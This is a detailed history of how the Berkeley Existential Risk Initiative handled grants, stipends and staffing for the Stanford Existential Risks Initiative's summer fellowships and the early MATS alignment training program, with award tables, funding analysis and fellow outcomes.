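# BERI's support for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, from 2020

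## What BERI and SERI are, and how the support began

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) is a group of Stanford University faculty and students who study and teach about dangers that could end human civilization. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US charity that gives money and administrative help to university researchers working on such dangers. Despite the similar names, BERI does not govern SERI, and it is not part of the University of California, Berkeley. It has supported SERI much as it supports other university groups, by receiving grants for them, paying people and doing practical work. The programs BERI helped include a summer research fellowship and the first rounds of MATS, a mentored training program in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend).

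An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. SERI and its funders often use a wider term, global catastrophic risk, for the risk of harm on a scale that could destroy civilization, whether or not civilization later recovered. SERI has never strictly separated the two terms. Although its name refers to existential risks, its stated goal at launch referred to global catastrophic risks and included extinction among them.

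### A course on human extinction

SERI began with a class. Stephen Luby, a Stanford professor of medicine who specializes in infectious disease, wanted to teach undergraduates about human extinction and needed a co-teacher. He wrote to Paul Edwards, whom Stanford had just hired and who had not yet left Michigan. By Edwards's account in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020), he knew nothing about Luby but agreed at once. They first taught "Preventing Human Extinction" in spring 2019, and the course had about 100 students in its second year.

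The course covered nuclear war, climate change, plague (natural or artificial) and uncontrollable artificial intelligence. Luby had been an epidemiologist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Edwards had worked on climate change for thirty years and, before that, on the role of computers in nuclear war. Between them, the professors had worked on every subject but AI. They also defined catastrophe narrowly. COVID-19 arrived in the course's second year, but Luby did not count it, because the worst cases he had in mind, short of extinction, were ones in which humanity loses its science and art with no hope of getting them back.

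In December 2019, before the initiative had a name, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to Stanford so that Luby and Edwards could add student research and a speaker series to their teaching, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*. Those two activities were the core of what SERI announced five months later. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a large grant-maker, and Good Ventures is a foundation that pays for many of the grants it recommends.

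SERI launched with Luby and Edwards as its leaders. The EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* gives the date as 15 May 2020. SERI is based at the Center for International Security and Cooperation, part of Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. The center's three partners in the launch were Stanford Global Health, the local effective altruism community, and the university's program in Science, Technology and Society, which Edwards directed. Besides the speaker series and the summer projects, the founders hoped to tie SERI's work to a new concentration in catastrophic risks within the Science, Technology and Society major.

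AI had no special place in SERI's work. Students who applied for the first summer proposed work on nuclear policy, bioengineering and "most of all, climate change", The Stanford Daily reported. *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a recommendation Founders Pledge wrote for philanthropists, describes three introductory reading groups that SERI was running a year later, on AI safety, biosecurity, and existential risk and the social sciences. The program of SERI's 2025 symposium still listed AI, climate change, biosecurity and nuclear threats together. The alignment training that made SERI's name familiar to AI researchers developed within an organization with much broader interests.

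### The students' part

Members of the effective altruism movement use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. Many give high priority to preventing human extinction, and some helped build SERI. Luby recalled that after the course's first run someone from the movement, "maybe Kuhan", got in touch, and that Open Philanthropy also contacted him. He meant Kuhan Jeyapragasan, a master's student in computer science and president of the student group Stanford Effective Altruism. The newspaper later amended its article to clarify that Jeyapragasan had designed SERI with others and had not connected the professors with the funder.

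Accounts of who founded SERI differ in emphasis. Founders Pledge traced it to the two professors' course. The student group Stanford EA, on its alumni page *Meet the Team*, credits Jeyapragasan and other members with founding it. In *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* (2021), Jeyapragasan counted getting SERI off the ground among the group's achievements, but added that it would have been impossible without the faculty directors and Open Philanthropy's support. Most likely, the professors contributed the course, their standing within the university and the first grant, while the students did much of the design and most of the work.

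Jeyapragasan said that a grant paid him to organize the student group, and that he spent around 40 hours a week on effective altruism while finishing his degree. By the summer of 2021, SERI had held an online conference with more than 1,000 attendees and was running a 70-person summer program. Student organizers, including Jeyapragasan, did almost all the work of running both. The faculty side had limited staffing too. Edwards had no tenured post at Stanford, and grants and gifts paid for his work. SERI was growing fast and was run largely by students, so it could clearly use administrative help from another organization.

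### What BERI does, and why a university group would want it

Andrew Critch founded BERI in 2017, and Sawyer Bernath has run it since 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. At first it gave grants to other nonprofits concerned with AI and existential risk, backed by about $5 million from the investor Jaan Tallinn by the end of its first year, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. It also supported the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at UC Berkeley. By early 2020 the separate Survival and Flourishing Fund had taken over most of the grant-making, and helping university groups became BERI's main work.

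Researchers at a rich university may still need a small charity to buy things for them, mostly because university channels are slow and bound by rules. *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty*, a forum post from inside BERI, gives examples of what these channels handle badly: hiring a research assistant for a month at two days' notice, paying a contractor in another country, keeping up a monthly software subscription, and buying from a supplier the university does not support. A charity outside the university can do these things directly.

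Ozzie Gooen, who assessed a grant to SERI for the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), thought BERI's main value, even more than its speed, lay in paying for a large class of things that universities tend not to fund. He suspected that the most prestigious universities sometimes have the tightest restrictions. BERI had helped Gooen himself pay contractors for a forecasting project, and he was confident he could not have managed it otherwise.

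Other users broadly agreed when BERI surveyed people at its 14 university collaborations in January 2022. They estimated that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it, and that another 54% would have happened more slowly or with more effort. These are guesses by satisfied users. Of the 58 people invited, 28 replied, and the invitations favored people BERI had helped recently. The answers were anonymous, so they cannot be tied to SERI, but they help explain why a new group would want the service.

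According to the forum post, most of BERI's collaborations were on AI research. SERI was a somewhat unusual client because of its interest in climate and nuclear war.

### When the support began

In January 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a general grant to BERI, hoping it would help the charity "establish new collaborations" (Good Ventures, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — General Support*). On 6 May 2020, *BERI seeking new collaborators* (sawyer, 2020) offered BERI's free services to a wider set of university groups and individual researchers. According to the post, BERI had by then provided more than $1 million in support, including at UC Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge.

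SERI launched nine days later. It would have been a natural applicant, but no application or acceptance from 2020 has been found, and that year's money did not come through BERI. The Stanford Daily reported that Open Philanthropy would fund 10 to 20 summer projects with stipends of $7,500 each, and did not mention BERI. The stipends, $75,000 to $150,000 in total, probably came from the $250,000 grant made to Stanford itself in December 2019, which was partly for student research and large enough to cover them.

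BERI's absence from the newspaper is weak evidence on its own, because people who thank their supporters tend to name the donor and forget the administrator. Jeyapragasan's August 2021 essay, for example, also credits Open Philanthropy and leaves out BERI, although BERI had certainly received money for SERI by then.

The grant records are better evidence. In the second half of 2020, Tallinn and Jed McCaleb each made an award to SERI through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists the charity that would receive each award, which in several cases is an intermediary. For both SERI awards, it is Stanford University. BERI is listed only for its own general support award. If BERI had already been handling SERI's donations, it would probably have been listed as the recipient of the SERI awards. In January 2021 Open Philanthropy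 again supported SERI directly, with a two-year grant listed in Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*.

In 2021, funding for SERI began to go through BERI. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on humanity's long-term prospects, included general support for SERI, paid through BERI, in a grant round dated 2 April 2021. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's first round of 2021 included an award from Tallinn to BERI for a "BERI-SERI Collaboration", according to Longterm Wiki's *General Support of BERI-SERI Collaboration*. The entry is dated January 2021, but the site dates many of the fund's awards to January or July, so the month probably indicates only the half-year of the round. In May 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to BERI for the stipends of SERI's summer fellows, as Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk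 Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowship* records. The funder and purpose were the same as the year before, but the recipient was now BERI. Open Philanthropy cited only its general grant to BERI and its direct grant to SERI as earlier support.

The earliest known grants to BERI for SERI are from 2021, but the two must have started working together somewhat earlier. Gooen noted that both Open Philanthropy and BERI had wanted SERI to draw on more funders, which means that BERI was already involved in SERI's finances when the Long-Term Future Fund considered the grant. It is hard to say how much earlier the relationship began, because BERI could have used its general funds to buy equipment or hire someone for SERI in 2020, and donors' lists of grants would not show that spending.

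BERI's next call for applicants does little to narrow down when the support began. In May 2022, sawyer (2022), in *BERI is seeking new collaborators (2022)*, put the total support at more than $4 million and named Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT "and elsewhere". Stanford had been added to the list since the call two years earlier. Cambridge was no longer named, presumably because it now fell under "elsewhere", so the list is only a selection. BERI's annual reports for 2020 and 2021, which summarize all its activities, are a good place to start looking for a more exact date. The charity lists them under BERI's *Transparency*.

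## How money and administration passed through BERI

The simplest example of the arrangement is Open Philanthropy's $210,000 award for stipends for SERI's 2021 summer fellows. The donor chose the program and named BERI as the recipient. BERI held the money until the program needed it, then paid the students. With other awards, BERI could also pay staff or suppliers. Public records cover the donor's decision well but the later steps much less well.

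### From the donor to the student

Claire Zabel investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, as she had its two earlier grants to Stanford for Luby and Edwards's work. Open Philanthropy therefore already knew SERI, and probably used BERI as a convenient way to pay for a program it wanted to support anyway. Because the grant's stated purpose was to provide stipends, BERI had little to decide. The next year's award was larger. According to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)*, BERI was to receive $400,000 to support its collaboration with SERI on the fellowship, and could spend it on running the program as well as on stipends.

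The payment from donor to BERI is harder to trace, because the donor who recommends a grant is often not the one who legally makes it. Many large donors use a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity that pays grants on the donor's advice. Grantable's profile of BERI, compiled from US tax filings, lists $19.6 million in grants to BERI between 2020 and 2024, including $12.9 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large host of such accounts. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Tallinn is among the three biggest payers. BERI warns that its own list of donors may name the adviser instead of the legal donor. The payment for a SERI award will therefore often appear in the tax filings under a name other than that of the donor who recommended it.

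Donors' records give the purpose of each award but not whom BERI paid or how much. A grant for another BERI client shows more clearly where the money went. In the round that included SERI, the Long-Term Future Fund also gave $48,000 through BERI for two research engineers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Both were already doing this work for the center, and a researcher there had told the fund manager who assessed the grant, when asked, that they were helpful. The center directed the work, the fund judged whether it was worth paying for, and BERI handled the money.

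SERI's fellowship very probably worked the same way, with SERI choosing the fellows, and there is no sign that BERI selected any of them. Open Philanthropy described the fellowship as SERI's program, and student organizers did almost all the work of running it in 2021. Students applied for the summer 2026 fellowship through Stanford's website, as Stanford University's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship* shows.

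The $210,000 may not have paid for every fellow in 2021 either. At the $7,500 stipend SERI offered in 2020, it would have covered 28 of the 70 people in the 2021 program, though SERI may have paid some of them less, or nothing. SERI also had a large direct grant that year, which Open Philanthropy intended partly for student fellowships, so some stipends may well have come from BERI and others from Stanford.

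### BERI as buyer and employer

BERI began helping university groups on a small scale. In a grant proposal to Open Philanthropy, BERI (2017) described itself as a way to hire contractors and part-time employees for occasional tasks. It asked for $403,890 to pay its core team and to hire staff for a collaboration with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and possibly another $245,810 to expand.

By the time it was working with SERI, BERI had a standard set of services. In its 2022 call for applicants, BERI offered to buy equipment, food and software, keep an Uber account for researchers' travel, and hire experts to support their research. It is not known which of these general offers SERI took up, but a program that brings dozens of students together for a summer needs most of them.

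BERI bought things for MATS and, at least by the time of its 2023 tax filing, also employed people who ran the program. LucidoData's profile of BERI, which reproduces pay data from that filing, includes two MATS co-directors among BERI's best-paid employees, one of them on $155,000. This makes it harder to describe BERI as a mere channel. BERI as an institution probably had little say in which scholars MATS admitted, but some of the people who did have a say may have been its employees. Employing people also brings duties such as payroll, tax and benefits.

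### The awards

BERI received nine known awards from four donors for SERI's work between April 2021 and June 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists the awards from Tallinn and from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. In the fund's process, each recommender estimates how much good additional money would do at each applicant, and each donor decides how much to rely on each recommender. Software calculates proposed grants from these numbers, and the donors can then adjust the amounts.

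| Date | Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | $60,000 | General support of SERI |
| First half of 2021 | Jaan Tallinn | $333,000 | BERI-SERI Collaboration |
| First half of 2021 | Jed McCaleb | $14,000 | BERI-SERI Collaboration |
| May 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $210,000 | Summer fellowship stipends |
| June 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $400,000 | Summer fellowship |
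| | Fellowship and general support | $1,017,000 | |
| November 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $195,000 | MATS, first cohort |
| April 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $1,008,127 | MATS, second cohort |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $2,047,268 | MATS, third cohort |
| June 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $428,942 | MATS, fourth cohort |
| | MATS | $3,679,337 | |
| | All awards | $4,696,337 | |

Open Philanthropy has dated its 2021 fellowship award to March in one place and May in another. Good Ventures gives May, which is more likely. The amount for each of the first two MATS cohorts is the sum of three grants.

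Open Philanthropy gave 91% of the money that BERI handled for SERI, and 78% of the total went to MATS, starting in 2022. The awards for MATS grew about fivefold from the first cohort to the second and then doubled for the third, which Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars* dates to November 2022.

Open Philanthropy made a separate grant for the fourth cohort to AI Safety Support, a charity that helps people get into AI safety research, so the small award for that cohort does not mean that MATS shrank. BERI continued to handle money for MATS after the grant descriptions stopped mentioning SERI. In November 2023 it received a further $2,641,368 for MATS, which the table omits because Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* names AI Safety Support as BERI's partner and does not mention SERI.

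### Why the awards are not spending

An award is the amount a donor announced or recommended, which can differ from the final payment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund warned that some grants in its 2021 round might never happen, for instance if the donors found them too hard to arrange. The Long-Term Future Fund said some of its final amounts were still uncertain. In January 2023, nine months after the award, Open Philanthropy changed the figure for the second MATS cohort.

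Even when BERI received an award in full, it did not always spend the money that year. Intellispect's profile of BERI, which also compiles tax data, lists revenue of $6.9 million and expenses of $3.4 million for 2022. Donors awarded BERI about $3.46 million for SERI's programs that year. BERI spent no more than that on all its work, including its collaborations with other universities, so it must have carried some of the SERI money into 2023. This is unsurprising because the largest of the year's awards came in November.

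BERI's own figures also make it unlikely that it had spent all the SERI money by mid-2023. In July 2023, BERI put its support for university groups since 2017 at more than $6 million. If that total included all $4.7 million of SERI's awards, SERI would account for as much as three-quarters of it, which is hard to believe given BERI's several years of work with Berkeley and Oxford. Either a good part of the money was still unspent, or BERI does not count stipends as "administrative and operational support", but the totals are too rough to show which.

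A proper figure for spending on SERI would have to come from BERI, which publishes annual reports and audited financial statements for each year from 2020 to 2023. The tax compilations cover the whole charity, so they show the most BERI could have spent on SERI in a year, but not how much went to SERI rather than other clients.

### Money that went straight to Stanford

BERI handled only part of SERI's money. The $250,000 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended in December 2019 went directly to Stanford. The January 2021 grant was for $1.5 million over two years, which Open Philanthropy expected the professors to use for student fellowships, research, career development, a speaker series and faculty support.

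Open Philanthropy later recommended a gift of $630,000 to SERI for general support, sometime after January 2021 and probably after June 2022. In June 2022, the EA Forum's entry on SERI listed Open Philanthropy's support as "over $1.5 million". That fits the two grants just described, which total $1.75 million, better than a total that includes the gift. If the gift did come after June 2022, it may have replaced the two-year grant as that grant ran out.

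The same entry credits the Survival and Flourishing Fund with $125,000, probably the total of the two awards from late 2020 for which Stanford was the receiving charity. It also lists $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund. This is the April 2021 grant in the table, which went through BERI, so adding it again would double-count it. The entry omits the $347,000 that Tallinn and McCaleb awarded to BERI for SERI. People who look up SERI's funding under SERI's name can easily miss grants made to BERI.

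Donors gave about $2.5 million directly and $4.7 million through BERI. Excluding MATS, they gave about $2.5 million directly and $1 million through BERI for the fellowship, the teaching and SERI's other activities. SERI kept receiving large grants through Stanford after it started working with BERI. Donors and organizers seem to have used BERI where they needed its flexibility. MATS was the clearest case, since Open Philanthropy wanted it to connect scholars with alignment researchers in Berkeley, and all of Open Philanthropy's known awards for the first three cohorts went through BERI.

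### What BERI itself contributed

Other donors funded nearly everything BERI is known to have paid for at SERI. No known grant or purchase for SERI came from BERI's general funds, though BERI did have such funds. The EA Forum lists $100,000 from the Future Fund and about $5 million from smaller or unnamed funders by July 2022, in addition to the money from BERI's main donors. BERI's most likely contribution from general funds was staff time. If it served SERI for free, as it promised its collaborators, the money for staff pay probably came from donors who gave to BERI for general support.

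The value of that work is a matter of opinion. The best evidence is still the survey of January 2022, in which BERI's collaborators estimated that about nine in ten of the projects it had helped would have been slower or harder without it, or would not have happened at all. BERI also asked whether it had ever made things worse. Of the 23 people who answered, 22 said no, and one thought it had slowed down or complicated 20% of their projects.

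The comments were warm. Several people praised how fast BERI replied, and one doubted they could have set up their organization without BERI. The complaints were mild. One person found BERI's advice good about 90% of the time and regretted having sometimes followed it. Another no longer qualified for BERI's help after leaving an organization and had to move the project's administration elsewhere.

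Besides the anonymity of the answers, there are two reasons to avoid applying these results to SERI. The averages treat every collaborator as having the same number of projects, which BERI acknowledged was false, so a researcher who needed one software subscription counts as much as the organizer of a summer program. The survey also came too early to cover most of the work on MATS.

SERI's own history is better evidence about the fellowship. SERI planned its first summer program in 2020 with no visible help from BERI, and Stanford has since handled applications itself. BERI therefore probably made the fellowship easier to run, but it would probably have gone ahead without BERI. There is no similar comparison for MATS, because BERI was involved from the first cohort.

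### BERI's ties to the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is easy to confuse with BERI because it took over most of BERI's early grant-making. Only one of the fund's two advisers, Andrew Critch, was on BERI's board when a writer described the fund as advised by the people on that board. The other adviser had left the board earlier that year. The description implied that BERI's board was advising on grants to BERI. Sawyer Bernath, who was also on the board, replied that the description was "not strictly true", and the writer corrected it. Bernath had never taken part in the fund's operations or evaluations, and said that doing so would be a major conflict of interest because BERI received so much money through the fund's rounds.

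Bernath's reply refutes the claim as worded, but some of the concern remains. BERI's founder had roles at both BERI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, as did the fund's other adviser until shortly before. The sums were large for a charity of BERI's size. In the first round of 2021, the fund listed BERI as the receiving charity for seven awards worth $1,149,000, of which SERI's share was 30%.

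However, six recommenders and the two donors set these amounts, not the fund's advisers. Any recommender could veto the group's endorsement of a grant. Four of the six agreed to be named, and none of those four was on BERI's board. Tallinn had also been giving to BERI since its first year, so he did not need an adviser to tell him about it.

SERI's funders overlapped in other ways. Oliver Habryka was a recommender in that round and a regular manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported SERI the same spring. The fund's chair, Asya Bergal, worked for Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy and BERI had both wanted SERI to find more funders. The ones it found belonged to the same small network and supplied less than a tenth of the money that donors awarded through BERI.

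## The summer research fellowships and what became of the fellows

A SERI fellow spends about ten weeks of the summer on a research project about a catastrophic risk, with a stipend and advice from a mentor who knows the subject. SERI also puts on talks and discussion groups. This format has hardly changed since 2020, but eligibility has changed. SERI took only Stanford students in 2020, accepted outsiders in 2021 and 2022, and had gone back to Stanford students by 2025. BERI's known awards for the fellowship date from the two years when outsiders could join.

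### From application to finished project

The first program ran remotely from 22 June to 28 August 2020. The Stanford Daily reported at the launch that applicants had to write a proposal and find a mentor. Twelve days later, its article *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020) described SERI matching applicants with mentors who knew the risk they wanted to study. SERI may have done this for students who had no mentor in mind.

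SERI received scores of applications, and the newspaper reported that accepting them all would have cost millions of dollars. At $7,500 per stipend, even $2 million would have paid for 266 students, so the estimate was probably rough. Still, SERI had far more applicants than the 10 to 20 projects it planned to fund. It invited students who weren't selected to do part-time projects or attend its speaker series.

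For a later summer, probably 2021, SERI wrote a guide for applicants, *Suggestions for Generating a Project Proposal for SERI's Summer Research Program*. A proposal had to be under 500 words and give a research question, a method, an argument that the work would reduce the risk of global catastrophe, and the applicant's main doubts. Applicants had to go beyond relevance and consider who might use their findings, and for what decisions.

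The guide gave examples of suitable and unsuitable projects. SERI would consider a study of the worst that could follow from solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), but the effects of climate change on health in California were out of scope. It considered ten weeks long enough to build simple models of how countries bargain in a crisis, but too short to find the government policies that would best reduce pandemic risk or to work out how humanity should govern all of AI. Applicants could bring half-formed ideas to office hours to narrow them down.

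By 2022 SERI had dropped the proposal from its application and was choosing people more than projects. Applicants answered short written questions, which a program coordinator assessed with a manager responsible for the relevant risk, such as AI or biosecurity. The manager then interviewed promising applicants and later arranged mentors for the fellows, sometimes according to their preferences. About 325 people applied and 33 took part, though another count puts the cohort at 28. That summer, almost every SERI fellow who answered a survey claimed less than half the credit for the idea behind their project. At a similar program in Cambridge, where the application included a long essay, most fellows claimed more than half.

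### Why a charity paid the fellows

In April 2021 SERI opened the fellowship to applicants anywhere in the world. The program was still online, so students abroad could take part. Demand was unusually high because the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, was not running its own summer fellowship that year. Its researchers helped with SERI's instead, and Founders Pledge described the two groups as co-hosts.

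The resulting program had 70 people. In *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI*, Jeyapragasan estimated that it provided a large majority of the world's internships on existential risk and the long-term future that year, and acknowledged that this was partly because of Oxford's absence. One student organizer ran much of the program within a year of joining the Stanford group.

BERI probably became involved because the program opened to people outside Stanford. Stanford can pay its own students through ordinary channels, but the fellowship now needed to pay stipends to dozens of people with no other connection to the university, some of them abroad, and BERI exists to make payments like these. Open Philanthropy recommended its first award to BERI for the fellowship the month after applications closed, which fits this explanation. Neither SERI nor Open Philanthropy is known to have given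 this as the reason.

The number of fellows covered by Open Philanthropy's $210,000 award is less clear. The award would have funded 28 stipends if SERI still paid $7,500 each in 2021, which is likely because it paid the same in 2022. Paying all 70 fellows at that rate would have cost $525,000. But the award also divides evenly into 70 stipends of $3,000, so the figure of 28 is only an illustration.

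In 2022, SERI ran the in-person part of the program in Berkeley rather than at Stanford, and paid for those fellows' travel and housing. It could not help with visas, so applicants from abroad could only take part remotely. If all 33 fellows received the full stipend, stipends totaled $247,500, which would have left about $150,000 of the year's $400,000 award for housing, travel and running the program. BERI could also find rooms in Berkeley for a dozen students more easily than a Stanford department could, though no record shows who found them.

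### What the fellows worked on

SERI's website has pages of featured projects for only the first two summers, as the menu of its *Proceedings of the 2024 SERI Conference* shows. Founders Pledge mentioned two earlier projects, which probably date from 2020 because it was writing at about the time SERI was choosing its second cohort. One was a study of the "nuclear hotline", the direct link that lets the leaders of nuclear powers talk in a crisis. The other was an attempt to forecast AI "takeoff", or how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

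The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship* lists nine projects. Judging by their titles, three were about AI, two about biological risks, and one each about nuclear risk, ecosystems, food after a catastrophe, and treaties to limit technology races. The treaty project may also have been partly about AI. Climate change had dominated the applications in 2020, but only the ecosystem project seems related to it. Nine projects from a program of 70 people are too few to establish a trend, especially since SERI picked them for display.

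Sage Bergerson's *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) was the most technical of the AI projects to appear as a paper. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program tries to infer what someone wants from how they act. This is harder with several people, because each person's choices depend on what the others are likely to do. It is harder still when people make mistakes, because the program can misread a mistake as a preference. Bergerson examined ways of learning from imperfect behavior and alternatives to the standard game-theory assumptions about how people in a group make choices. According to the paper's Alignment Forum version, the work came out of SERI's AI safety division. It appeared within days of the end of the summer.

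The fellow on the food project tried to design balanced diets from foods that people could still produce if smoke from a nuclear war, or ash from a huge volcanic eruption, blocked enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years. Another 2021 fellow used the history of nuclear espionage to draw tentative lessons for governing AI, and concluded that even the slight gain in speed from spying may have mattered strategically.

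### What the fellows said about it

In 2022, SERI and two similar programs, in Cambridge and Switzerland, jointly surveyed their 78 fellows at the beginning, middle and end of the summer. These surveys are the best evidence of what the fellowship did for people, though they don't cover what happened after the summer. Fifty fellows completed the last survey, but the organizers could match only 25 of those responses to answers from the first.

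The most striking result was that fellows' estimates of their chance of spending at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk did not measurably rise. The average was already about 80% when they arrived, which left little room for an increase and must be part of the explanation. A program that picks one in ten applicants, from people who already read effective altruism forums, will mostly get people who have already decided on such a career.

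At a summer program at the University of Chicago, by contrast, about two-thirds of the fellows were new to effective altruism or existential risk. Its organizer reported a dramatic increase in how important the newcomers thought the subject was, and many of them said for the first time that they intended to work on it. Committed students are more likely to end up in the field, but a fellowship is more likely to change the plans of students who are not yet committed. The Swiss organizers had deliberately admitted some applicants who were less familiar with the subject for that second reason.

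Fellows rated their gain in research skill at 5.7 on a ten-point scale, where 5 represented an academic internship of the same length. Yet they felt no more comfortable taking on a large research project at the end than at the start. They may have learned how hard research is, or overrated what they had learned. Mentors' assessments would help show which explanation is right, but the survey did not include them.

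Contacts were among the benefits fellows valued most, but they were harder to make remotely. Fully remote fellows left with about four people they would feel comfortable asking for a career favor, compared with about ten for other fellows. Nearly two-thirds of SERI's 2022 cohort was remote. Opening the program to the world let more people take part, but many of them got less out of it.

### Where they went

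Bergerson is the clearest case of a fellow who stayed at SERI, moving from research into field-building, the work of bringing people into a field and training them. On 1 April 2022, seven months after finishing the paper, Bergerson announced the next summer's fellowship on the EA Forum and later helped organize the joint survey.

Lennart Heim's later career is more prominent, but its link to the fellowship is less certain. In the autumn of 2021, Heim published a four-part series about compute, the processing power that AI systems need, and how governments might use it to govern AI. The EA Forum files the series under SERI. Heim later led research on compute at RAND, the US policy research organization, and taught at its graduate school, according to Just Security's undated profile, *Lennart Heim*. Heim probably wrote the series as a fellow, and if so, the summer project became the subject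 of Heim's career. The SERI label does not prove this, because the forum also uses it for conference announcements and a general review of alignment research.

The student organizers' later careers are evidence about running SERI, not about being a fellow. According to Stanford EA, Jeyapragasan set up AI safety programs at MIT and Harvard, then went to Civitech to work on strengthening democracy. The student group also lists Felipe Calero Forero, who graduated in 2023 and researched compute governance and AI policy at RAND and at GovAI, an AI governance research group. No public source shows that Calero Forero was a fellow.

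Even a much longer list would be weak evidence of what the fellowship caused. There is no public roster, so nobody outside SERI can work out what share of fellows stayed in the field. Fellows who stayed are easy to find because they publish and have professional profiles that mention the subject, while those who left for unrelated work have little reason to mention the fellowship.

The bigger problem is that these people might have done the same work anyway. Comparing them with SERI's rejected applicants, of whom there were nearly 300 in 2022, wouldn't settle the question. SERI tried to pick the best applicants, so its fellows should have done better on average even if the summer had no effect. A fairer test would compare the fellows who barely got in with the applicants who narrowly missed. With 33 places, that would leave perhaps ten people on each side, too few to detect anything but a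 very large effect. No such comparison is public for any year.

In the joint survey, the organizers asked fellows what they would have done if they had not been accepted. The common answers were an unrelated internship, research or study on their own, or nothing related to their careers. The fellowship probably changed what many of them did that summer. It is much more doubtful that it changed their next five years, since they arrived expecting to work in the field.

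When Founders Pledge recommended SERI to donors, it had cautioned that undergraduates might not be able to do much about existential risk for many years, and that by then SERI would be one influence among many. The 2021 fellows have now had five years, long enough for some to have finished a doctorate, so donors would learn more from a follow-up survey now than they did from the three surveys in 2022.

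### The fellowship in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the fellowship was again open only to Stanford students. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's call for applications, *SERI Summer Fellowship*, offered ten weeks of full-time research with weekly advice from a faculty member, a postdoctoral researcher or an industry expert.

The 2026 terms were much the same. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative offered a stipend of $8,000, $500 more than in 2020, and a workspace in Encina Hall, its host center's building. Fellows had to be on campus full-time, attend weekly seminars, and finish with a poster and a presentation. The dates, 22 June to 28 August, were the same as in the first program. Stanford's application site listed 164 active applications after the March deadline, about half as many as in 2022 but still a lot for a program limited to one university.

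Stanford listed the 2026 fellowship under the Center for International Security and Cooperation and did not mention BERI. BERI's last known award for the fellowship is from June 2022. A program that pays Stanford students to work in a Stanford building has little need for an outside charity, so BERI has probably stopped supporting the fellowship, though it could still be helping with small purchases that no public record would show.

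## From SERI to MATS and later AI safety work at Stanford

The summer fellowship went back to serving only Stanford students, while MATS, which began as a SERI project in the autumn of 2021, soon moved its main program to Berkeley and became an independent charity in 2024. SERI's effect on AI safety work at Stanford is harder to identify, partly because much of that work began before SERI.

### The first two cohorts

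Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop worked on SERI's hackathons and summer research programs before starting MATS with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Six weeks into the trial, the three wrote in *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* (Zhang, Hubinger and Warlop, 2021) that they wanted more people to work on alignment theory, the study of how, in general terms, AI systems might end up with the wrong goals and how to prevent it.

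Hubinger was the only mentor. To finish the trial, each scholar chose a piece of existing research from Hubinger's list, usually a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, and wrote a clearer and fuller version of it. The organizers planned to publish 10 to 15 of these over ten days in December. Hubinger would then decide who went on to do original research with a mentor, and the organizers also asked readers for their opinions. This way, they could check whether scholars understood the field before they took up more of a researcher's time, although explaining existing ideas well takes different skills from coming up with new ones.

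Open Philanthropy described the research stage as two months of supervised work on alignment problems. The first scholars also had office space and housing. BERI received Open Philanthropy's grants for the cohort, so it probably paid for at least some of this.

In *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, Kidd, Warlop and Zhang (2022) announced a second, longer program with six mentors. Scholars would first spend four weeks reading and discussing a research agenda for about ten hours a week, then two weeks on a trial project with a mentor. Those who did well would spend eight weeks in Berkeley. They would get $6,000 for the first two stages and $16,000 at the end, with housing and other expenses paid. Open Philanthropy now said MATS offered talks and workshops as well as mentoring, and a way to meet Berkeley's alignment researchers.

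Kidd and colleagues thought mentors' time was the scarcest resource, so they let each mentor set the selection questions and preferred to reject a strong applicant rather than admit a weak one. They also believed that many capable people stayed out of the field for ordinary reasons, such as not knowing anyone in it or not being able to take the risk. The design did not entirely fit that belief because, as one reader pointed out, cautious undergraduates might not apply if they could lose their summer place after the trial project. The reader suggested letting scholars try several mentors, as some doctoral programs do.

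MATS also accepted international students, who would enter the United States on business-visitor visas. SERI's summer fellowship, also in Berkeley that year, did not offer help with visas.

### How MATS left SERI

*SERI MATS Program* (Kidd, Warlop and Smith, 2022) invited applications for the third cohort in October 2022. By then, MATS had at least 17 mentors, including BERI's founder, Andrew Critch. The program still used SERI's name, including for its fourth cohort in the summer of 2023.

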